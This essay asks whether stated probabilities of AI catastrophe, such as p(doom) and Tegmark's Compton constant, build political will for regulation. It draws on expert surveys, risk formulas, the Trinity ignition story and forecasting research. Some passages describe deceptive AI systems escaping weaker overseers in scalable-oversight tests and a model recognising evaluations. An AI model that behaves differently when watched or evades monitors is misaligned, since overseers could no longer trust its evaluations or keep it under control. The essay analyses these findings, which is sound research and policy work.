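# Do explicit probabilities of AI catastrophe build political will for regulation?

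## What a risk probability states and what political will means

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who work on AI have shared such estimates for years. In September 2026, one of these estimates reached the general public. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

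Some AI researchers believe that numbers like this one would lead governments to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Others answer that the numbers are guesses, that they mislead, or that a government could as easily cite one to permit a risk as to forbid it. Both sides rely on the probability of something that has never happened and on political will, and both ideas are hard to define.

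### Reading "10% within a decade"

Anyone who hears Hubinger's claim needs to know which event he means, over what time span and under what conditions, and whose judgement the claim reflects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could wreck civilisation, sets a similar requirement for anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe; they should also state the evidence and assumptions behind it.

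Most of the confusion about a risk probability starts with which event it refers to. Scribner notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Researchers often speak of existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and also any permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Such a loss could come about through slow changes in institutions, without a sudden disaster.

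Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set a far lower threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts about outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. For "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities that could let an AI system do mass harm, the experts gave an average 21.5% chance of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030. Someone who takes that figure as the chance of extinction is picturing a death toll several thousand times larger than the survey's threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

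Even small changes in wording can change the probabilities that experts report. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked some AI researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI is to cause such an outcome, and the median was 10%, even though everything that fits this narrower description also fits the broader one. No respondent saw both versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

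The time span is just as easy to misstate. Hubinger spoke of "the next decade", which runs to 2036, but the summary at the top of the L.A. Times article gives "this decade", which had little more than three years left.

The yearly risk implied by a 10% probability of catastrophe depends on the period it covers. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, humanity gets through ten years with probability (1 − *r*)¹⁰. A 10% risk over ten years makes this probability 0.9, so *r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. (It is slightly more than 1% because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before.) If the same 10% covers only the rest of this decade, the yearly risk is about 3%. If a yearly risk of 1.05% continues for a century, the total risk is 65%.

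A constant rate describes AI risk poorly, though. Someone who expects the danger to begin with superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would assign little risk to the years before it arrives and a great deal to the years just after. The yearly figure is useful for comparing AI with other hazards, but not for forecasting the risk in a particular year.

A risk probability can also depend on a condition, which people tend to leave unstated. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay by a writer who wants people worried about AI to drop the term, lists several of its possible meanings, including the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years and the chance that, if superintelligence arrives, everyone dies shortly afterward. Someone who thinks superintelligence will never arrive could still consider the second nearly certain.

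A risk probability also depends on the policy it assumes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book talk and told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer before the talk fell between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI extinction, which may have raised the answers, and Kestin and Soares accept that the assumption may have raised them too. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century rests on the opposite assumption, that humanity will put serious effort into reducing the risk. Without that effort the figure would probably be far higher, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). One person could therefore give 50% under the first assumption and another 10% under the second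 without disagreeing.

For a legislator, the gap between the risk with and without a policy is more useful than either number alone, because it estimates how much the policy would reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for both numbers. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the estimate for misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, fell by 8 points to 9%. The mitigations were described only briefly, so different experts may have had different policies in mind.

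A forecast for a specific event under stated conditions is much more useful to a legislator than an unconditional 10% chance of AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, who estimated the chance that humans cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% on the assumption that AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Nobody can sensibly use an unconditional 10% to show that regulation is unnecessary if that figure already assumes future regulation.

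Finally, a risk probability depends on who estimates it. Scribner's collection of p(doom) estimates includes about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Each of these is one person's expectation, but a group's figure also depends on which statistic someone chooses to summarize the answers. A headline writer could accurately cite either the 5% median that Grace and colleagues report or the 16.2% mean, which is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

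### Where the number comes from

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, distinguish three ways to arrive at a probability. One is to count past events, as insurers do. To price a driver's risk, an insurer looks up accidents among similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, then narrows the group by age or type of car. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and human extinction has no obvious one.

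A forecaster can also model the process that leads to the event. For asteroids this works well, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the large ones from the relation between size and frequency. For AI, the usual model is a chain of steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a compact example:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within the chosen time span, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The other two are chances of failure after a takeover: p₃ that the AI is misaligned, and p₄ that an aligned AI still resists correction. All four inputs are opinions, even though the formula combines them exactly. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 14.8%. Lowering the chance of takeover from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the result to 3%.

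In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) built an estimate by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises, and by May 2022 he put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He warned that people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the product. For example, ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%. He treated the product as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true.

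Nearly every p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses a person's judgement of how likely an event is, given what they know. This is true even of those calculated with a formula. In 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, put the risk at 10% to 20%. Scribner reports that he called such estimates "a wild guess".

Expert elicitation is the general name for structured ways of collecting expert judgements. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and give reasons, read what the others wrote, and then revise their answers. Their study ran for three rounds. The exchange clears up disagreements that come only from reading the question differently, and anonymity reduces the influence of famous experts, but the method cannot supply missing facts. Saeri and colleagues write that the results "summarize expert belief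 rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted events happen, and for extinction there is no record to check.

A risk probability can express both randomness and ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but depending on the hidden sides, it could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. The roll itself is random, but your uncertainty about the hidden sides is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance, and you could end it by turning the die over.

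Lohn argues convincingly that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance. Researchers can measure how often a model keeps up a deception in a test, but they have no comparable measurement of how a society would respond to a deceptive system outside the test. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe may therefore be unstable. An insurer's 10%, based on data from a million drivers, will barely change next year, but a p(doom) of 10% could move to 2% or 50% after a single surprising experiment, which makes it difficult to write into law.

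### Political will as a ladder

Politicians and campaigners mostly mention political will when they think it is missing. *Understanding change as politics not political will* (Pedley, 2024), a British government note, repeats an old complaint that the term is "never defined except by its absence". *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) defines it as the extent of committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. Enough decision makers have to support the policy to get it through, and they have to agree on the problem and roughly what to do about it.

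Will in this sense is an intention, and nobody can observe an intention directly. What outsiders can observe is how much cost those in power accept for a policy. The signs form a rough ladder, from cheap to expensive:

1. Attention: decision makers discuss the problem, ask for briefings or hold hearings.
2. Public statements, which are awkward to take back. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote an open letter urging the heads of AI companies to pause development.
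3. Bills. Sanders then introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator has safety rules in place.
4. Votes or budgets, where legislators go on record or take money from some other purpose.
5. Binding rules, with someone to enforce them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one law on independent bodies that check AI systems for compliance with state law, and another that sets up a registry and standards for AI auditors.

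The ladder can overstate or understate political will. Post and colleagues describe governments that pass a programme but don't fund it adequately, or study an issue "to death", so a law without inspectors may belong several rungs lower. Inaction, however, does not prove indifference. Pedley stresses collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from a change but each waits for the others to move. AI has an obvious one, because a developer that slows down for safety bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everybody. A country in a race with another may see its own position the same way.

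Political will can also differ between levels of government. In the United States, federal policy shifted toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### From a number to a rule

The claim that probabilities build political will is a causal claim with four steps. Someone produces a number, decision makers or the voters they answer to believe it, they feel that a risk of that size is unacceptable, and then they act.

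Any step in this chain can fail. AI companies may decline to produce a number, or experts may produce so many that a politician can pick a convenient one. An estimate is hard to believe when the person giving it calls it a gut feeling. People who do believe it may still accept a 10% risk for the sake of large benefits, or because they fear a rival country will build the technology first. To rule that out, a government needs a risk threshold, a level above which it forbids an activity or requires it to be made safer. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", but they find that the mechanisms that enforce such limits in other industries are missing or only starting to develop for AI. Alarmed legislators also have to agree on a remedy, and the Sanders bill and the Californian audit laws respond to public worry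 about AI in very different ways.

A fair test would compare a warning that contains a number with the same warning in words, but real events seldom allow this comparison. Hubinger's estimate came in the same week that his colleague Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, and shortly after a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI had hacked another company, so whatever lawmakers did next had several possible causes.

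People take four main positions on how probabilities of AI catastrophe should inform regulation. The physicist Max Tegmark and his co-authors want AI companies to calculate the probability that humans lose control of artificial superintelligence, which they call the Compton constant, and expect the result to lead to regulation. Others want experts to state the probabilities they already hold, arguing that educated guesses, however unreliable, are all anyone has. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments should not base policy on these numbers, because nobody can justify them to the people the policy would burden. Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

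## The proposal that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control

In May 2025, Tegmark proposed that companies calculate the Compton constant, the probability of losing control, before they build a superintelligence. He works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems. It was not enough for companies to "feel good about it", he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. "They have to calculate the percentage." His precedent was the physicist Arthur Compton, who, according to a well-known story, let the first atomic bomb test go ahead only after working out the odds that it would set fire to the atmosphere.

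According to the Guardian, which first published the remarks, Tegmark expected that if several companies calculated the probability and agreed on the result, their agreement would create the "political will" for global safety regimes.

This argument has some merit, but only when the estimates are large. People easily dismiss a campaigner who puts the risk at 90%, because they expect campaigners to be alarmed. A company has strong commercial reasons to report a small risk, so a large estimate from its own engineers would sound like an admission, and similar estimates from three rivals would be hard to dismiss. A company that reported a risk of one in a million would reassure only the people who already trusted it.

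By the end of 2025, Tegmark was describing a way to build political will that didn't involve calculating a probability. In a debate transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he defended a public statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. His opponent, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the idea was too vague to put into a law. Tegmark answered that the vagueness was deliberate. People first agree that they want some kind of ban, the agreement creates political will, and experts then work out the details. This argument relies on moral agreement among the public, whereas in May he had wanted companies to agree on a number. Evidence that messages about consensus move voters would support the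 later argument, but it wouldn't show that the calculation is necessary.

### What the constant measures

The technical basis for the proposal is *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper that Tegmark wrote with three MIT students. It examines a popular plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people. In this plan, a weaker AI system that humans trust supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. The paper mentions the Compton constant, written as *p*, only in its closing suggestions for future work.

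This is not the same thing as p(doom). The event is loss of control, which need not kill anybody, and the probability is conditional on someone building a superintelligence and trying to contain it. It also covers a single attempt. Companies will not stop after one system, so Engels and colleagues add a formula for what happens when the attempts continue. If a new one comes after every interval τ, and any failure is permanent, the probability that humans are still in control at time *t* is

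P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

The control half-life is the time at which this probability has fallen to one half:

t½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

At *p* = 0.1 the half-life is ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.9, or about 6.6 periods. At *p* = 0.01 it is about 69 periods.

The length of a period matters as much as the percentage. Suppose one company takes a 10% risk of losing control once a year and another takes a 1% risk every month. The second company takes a much smaller risk each time, but its cumulative risk reaches 50% sooner, after 69 months (under six years) rather than 6.6 years. A regulator therefore can't judge the danger from a percentage without knowing the interval. Tegmark's demand for "the percentage" leaves out the interval, but Engels and colleagues want both quantities, and they suggest that wise policy could do a lot to reduce how often anyone takes the risk.

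The word "constant" is also misleading. The formula assumes the same *p* at every attempt, but in the paper's own results oversight becomes less reliable as the gap between the overseer and the system widens. If that gap grew with each new system, *p* would rise and the formula would overestimate the half-life, though it would underestimate it if researchers learned from near misses.

### Where the 90% comes from

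News reports in May 2025 said that Tegmark and his students had calculated a 90% risk. Their paper gives no value for the Compton constant. It estimates that trusted AI overseers would control a much stronger system 9.4% to 51.7% of the time, depending on the test.

Those success rates correspond to failure rates of 48.3% to 90.6%, so the 90% in the news matches the worst results. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark said that control fails 92% of the time "in our most optimistic scenario". The published rates do not support this, since the lowest failure rate is 48.3%. Oversight generally gets worse as the system gets stronger, but in the test with that lowest rate, success levels off near 50%, which is what an overseer would achieve by guessing at random.

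Engels and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They simulated single rounds of oversight and combined the results mathematically into a chain, although in reality one failure could make the next more likely. Their AI systems behaved deceptively because a prompt told them to, whereas the real worry is that training will make a system deceptive. Their score for general ability is imperfect, and an AI that plans an escape in a simulation may be unable to carry it out. They present the work as a first small step and expect that estimating *p* will require more realistic tests.

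Tegmark's figure also depends on policy. He told Ball that the risk was "definitely over 90%" if governments continued to have no AI equivalent of a drug regulator. Later in the conversation he called himself quite optimistic, because he expects both China and the United States to stop companies from building AI they cannot control. Ball put the chance of an extinction-scale catastrophe at about 0.01%, but later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he finds the concept unserious. The estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000, partly because they describe different events.

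Still, the best argument for making companies show their calculations is that other people can check them, which nobody can do with a number that someone makes up in conversation. Anyone who doubts the failure rates can look at the tests and say which assumption is wrong, as in the last few paragraphs. Tegmark invited people with a better plan for controlling superintelligence to publish it and let others scrutinise it.

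### The calculation before Trinity

The story behind the constant's name is less certain than the mathematics. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division of the American atomic bomb project, told it in a 1991 interview, which Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. At a small meeting of physicists at Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made the air hot enough, one such reaction might set off the next until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take the question to Compton, his superior. Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

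Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski examine the problem in much more detail at Los Alamos. The surviving account is the laboratory's report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic test, Trinity. For a nuclear fire to spread, the reactions have to release energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. Even with extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts, the three physicists found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could reach. They added that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental foundation, and that further work was highly desirable.

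None of this includes a probability. The number first appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine. In her article, Compton would have stopped the project if the odds had come out higher than three in a million, and they came out slightly lower. Horgan and PC Gamer both put the odds themselves at slightly less than one in three million, a ninth of Buck's limit. Engels and colleagues give less than 3 in 100,000, which is ten times Buck's limit and 90 times Horgan's figure.

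Bethe rejected all of them. After a 1975 article revived Buck's story, he wrote that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and so still had the fear in mind after the war. Engels and colleagues call the story "apocryphal", but in their next sentence they treat the estimate as the reason Compton supported the test.

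If Bethe is right, the physicists went ahead because they had an argument from physics and did not need a probability. The 1.6 was a safety margin, calculated with assumptions tilted toward disaster. There was still some chance that the argument contained a mistake. Los Alamos physicists later made one when they overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and in 1954 their Castle Bravo bomb exploded with two and a half times the force they had predicted. A credible probability for Trinity would therefore have been mostly an estimate of how often good physicists make such mistakes, which a calculation about nitrogen could not have supplied.

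### A model nobody has

Konopinski and his colleagues could choose assumptions that made disaster more likely in their calculations because they knew which quantities mattered. No one has identified the equivalent quantities for a superintelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes assessing the risk of losing control as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Tegmark and Russell both sat on its steering committee, so this is hardly their opponents' view.

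Researchers can measure some of the inputs to *p*, such as whether an AI system resists being shut down or can copy itself to other computers. Calculating *p* from those measurements is harder. Casper and Mindermann point out that the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst a system could do. Some systems can also tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, saw so much of this awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

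It is possible to write down a formula anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a model in which the danger at each moment depends on how capable AI is, how fast it is advancing and how much safety researchers have learned. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

With the model's baseline settings and no agreement to slow development, P is 75%, which corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. Halving the danger throughout lowers P to 50%, and dividing it by ten lowers P to 13%.

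As with the formula for p(doom), the result depends on the settings. One of them is that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds, which nobody has measured. A model like this can still help a government compare policies, since the same guesses apply to each policy. But a company that had to produce a percentage could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing settings that its critics could not refute.

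### A number that permits the risk

In Engels and colleagues' account, Compton calculated a low probability of catastrophe and the test went ahead. This makes it an odd precedent for people who want such a calculation to stop a project.

A company that calculated a 1% chance of losing control could present the result as clearance to proceed, and a government that did not want to regulate could cite it. If several companies agreed on 1%, their consensus might create political will to leave them unregulated. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) illustrates how large that risk is by imagining a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, an AI company that took a 1% risk with everyone's future would not have asked for their consent.

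High estimates have not stopped the leading AI companies from trying to build superintelligence so far either. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said in November 2026 that the heads of these companies put the chance of extinction at 10% to 50% if they succeed (NDTV, *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*). Tegmark himself said in the debate with Ball that the companies' leaders were "clearly comfortable with 5% or 10%".

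A probability can be used to forbid something only if someone sets a risk threshold before the result comes in. In Buck's version of the Compton story, the threshold is three in a million. Tegmark's demand of May 2025, as the press reported it, does not include one, although the paper opens with the numerical limits that American regulators set for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Without a threshold, each company would calculate its own risk and then decide for itself whether that risk was acceptable.

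Companies have been reluctant to set limits that could bind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores every company below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Their documents often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if they approached certain danger thresholds.

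These grades call for some caution because the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Tegmark co-founded it, and Russell sits on the panel that awards the grades. Still, companies have retreated from their safety pledges. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report, describes how Anthropic removed a promise to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would overtake it. Casper and Mindermann also mention companies that revised their safety rules after crossing a threshold in the old ones. Such companies would probably find it no harder to change a numerical threshold, or to adjust the risk calculation until the result fitted.

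### Independent review and the burden of proof

In his debate with Ball, Tegmark said AI companies should quantify harms and benefits, as drug companies do, and give the results to experts with no financial stake. This is his answer to the complaint that companies would be assessing themselves. Casper and Mindermann write that the technical means for such outside review are known to be possible. Ideally, auditors could examine a system without access to its inner parameters, which are a trade secret, and without the company finding out which tests they ran. But few organisations undergo safety audits, and it is unclear how much access an auditor needs for each kind of test.

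Independent reviewers would catch a company that had chosen settings that made its results look better, but they could not supply the missing theory because they do not have it either.

The reply to that problem is to require companies to prove that their systems are safe. A company that doesn't know the risk then has to keep its system off the market, whereas a law that only requires a calculation lets it publish its best guess and carry on. Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects its makers had not foreseen. He mistakenly placed the disaster in the United States, but the American case supports his argument. Frances Kelsey, an official at the American drug regulator, kept thalidomide off the market there by asking for better safety data than the manufacturer could provide. When she first refused to approve it, she did not know about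 the birth defects and did not need to estimate their probability.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Russell asks AI companies to prove that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. He writes that they instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and that they "can neither justify nor improve those numbers". In September 2026 he responded to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of AI. Russell said in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that slowing down alone meant heading for a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He compared the requirement for proof to a barrier across a track, which a developer may cross only after demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties.

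Russell describes his limit, a one in a hundred million chance per year, as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. But it is ten thousand times stricter than the reactor limit that Engels and colleagues cite, which is a one in 10,000 chance per year of damage to the core. The stricter limit is easier to defend by counting expected deaths. If losing control killed everyone in a world of 8 billion people, Russell's limit would mean about 80 expected deaths a year, while a limit of one in 10,000 would mean 800,000.

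Such a small risk is hard to prove. To be 95% confident that a yearly failure rate is below one in a hundred million, a tester would need about 300 million years of operation without a failure. Running many copies of a system at once would shorten the wait, but only if their failures were independent, and copies of the same AI are likely to fail in the same way. The alternative is to argue from how the system works, as the Los Alamos physicists did about nitrogen. But that argument would also have to be extraordinarily reliable, and even some of the best physicists in the world misjudged Castle Bravo. For now, a regulator who enforced Russell's limit would have to refuse every application for a superintelligence.

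Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators do not make a manufacturer prove that its plane will never crash, he said. They check that the turbine blades and many other parts meet technical standards. Good standards come from experience, and there has not yet been time to gain it with AI. He expected officials on a licensing body to approve useful models unanimously if they had to vote only on whether a model would take over the world. But he doubted that democratic politics would keep their task so narrow, and he worried that officials who also had to consider lost jobs might block a model that would do a great deal of good.

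Tegmark offered to begin with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the US government. This would be a heavy requirement for a company building superintelligence. Tegmark expects that no company could make such a case yet, and he would be content to wait twenty years for one. His rule would therefore work as a ban until the science was good enough to support such a case. Tegmark more or less intends this effect, which Ball considers a drawback.

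A legislature would need a great deal of political will to pass such a rule, which is a problem for the original argument, because the calculation was supposed to create that will. Ball thought that if enough credible people backed a test of whether a model is safe, the companies would probably run it without a law. But companies that have dropped promises to pause because their rivals made none have the same reason to avoid publishing an alarming number alone. Tegmark has since become more pessimistic about the companies. Newsbomb's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»* ("AI is already out of control") summarises an interview in which he says that the heads of the leading companies understand the danger but do not trust one another enough to stop, and that the rest of the world has to step in. If he is right, the companies are unlikely to agree on a number before others step in.

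## The case for stating expert judgement as a number

AI companies may never agree on a calculated probability of AI catastrophe, but many experts already have a rough one in mind. Those who want experts to state it openly accept that nobody can calculate the chance, but argue that governments have to act on somebody's judgement anyway, and that an official learns more from "about 10%" than from "a real danger".

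### What people hear in "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence officers warned their government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

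A vague phrase may have contributed to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which the United States sent Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement. The general who wrote the report had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good".

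Words can also make a serious risk sound negligible. Kent noticed that an analyst who calls a 30% chance "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than he intends, even though a 30% chance of something important matters a lot. Similarly, most people would call a 10% chance of human extinction "unlikely", the same word they would use for a 10% chance of rain.

Kent's remedy was to tie five phrases to ranges of probability. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5. He had first tried eleven phrases, but decided that analysts' evidence usually could not justify such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought even five gave language a bogus precision, and warned that many readers would ignore the definitions. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found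 general agreement about what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

Critics of AI risk probabilities can also cite Kent. He wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", with no modifier, for important events whose odds they could not estimate. He also complained about officials who demanded estimates of the unknowable by flattering experts and threatening to ask someone less qualified. When his office gave in, it called the results assumptions rather than estimates. It once printed a red warning over some speculative tables in case somebody separated them from the text, but nobody can attach such a warning to a p(doom) once a journalist has quoted it.

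### Probabilities for events that happen once

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks it is worth stating odds even for unique events, such as human extinction from AI. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he points out that everyone already describes such events as likely or unlikely. A team of engineers might reasonably conclude that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, but "unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency would plan differently for each.

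Some people complain that a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. Alexander replies that a probability describes only how likely the outcomes are relative to each other. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin and also, as far as you can tell, for a coin that you know is biased but not in which direction. You know much more about the fair coin, and anyone interested can ask how much you know.

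This is a good answer in a conversation but a weaker one in politics. A senator who reads "10%" in a headline usually can't question the person who said it, so whoever publishes the number needs to publish the reasons with it.

Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, who might put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their numbers would do better than one who guessed. To anyone who objects that a one-off event can't have a probability, Alexander suggests calling the number a "shmrobability" and using it the same way.

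The trader has a reason to trust Samotsvety because the team has answered many similar questions, but nobody has such a record on extinction. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more loosely than those about impeachment, but still thinks a number is the best way to express a loosely held opinion. He goes too far when he adds that someone who knew nothing about the danger should say 50%. If that person divided the future into extinction, a permanent loss of control and neither, the same reasoning would give each a one-third chance. His better point is that nobody is that ignorant. We know, for instance, that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a minor invention such as a new nutcracker.

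Numbers also make it easier to see when a person's beliefs conflict. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. She adds that if the attack happened, she would raise her estimate of a catastrophe to one in a thousand. These answers conflict, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times her overall estimate. The conflict would have been much harder to notice if she had called the catastrophe "very unlikely" and the attack "worrying".

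Forecasters can revise a number as evidence comes in, and other people can see by how much. A good method should produce different figures if the world has changed, although Narayanan and Kapoor count it against extinction forecasts that a repeat of the same tournament might do so. In late January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", which Kent had listed among the expressions analysts use to avoid committing themselves. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December. They raised it to 45% by late January and to 70% by 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. One success is weak evidence for a forecasting method, but anyone could follow how the forecasters' view was changing.

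The last advantage of a number is that other people can score it against what happens. If someone keeps underestimating AI progress, others have a reason to discount their view of AI's dangers. Although nobody can ever score a forecast of extinction itself, people can score forecasts of the steps that might lead to it.

### Testing numbers against words

Friedman, a political scientist, has spent years testing whether officials do better with numbers. Friedman's work with Baker used 888,328 forecasts about world politics that 1,832 volunteers had made as percentages. The researchers rounded them as if the volunteers had been able to use only words, then compared the errors of the rounded and original forecasts. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores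 are better. A 60% forecast of an event that happened scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

Rounding forecasts to two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", increased the average error by 31%. Rounding to three categories increased it by 12%. Rounding to the seven defined phrases that American intelligence agencies use increased it by less than 1% overall, but by about 6% for superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants.

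Most of the benefit comes from replacing vague words, and Kent's defined phrases would provide much of it. AI catastrophe is an exception because the lowest of the seven phrases covers everything from 1% to 5%, a range in which many experts' estimates fall and within which the expected number of deaths varies fivefold. The volunteers also made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the questions closed, so the results may not hold for forecasts about the next decade.

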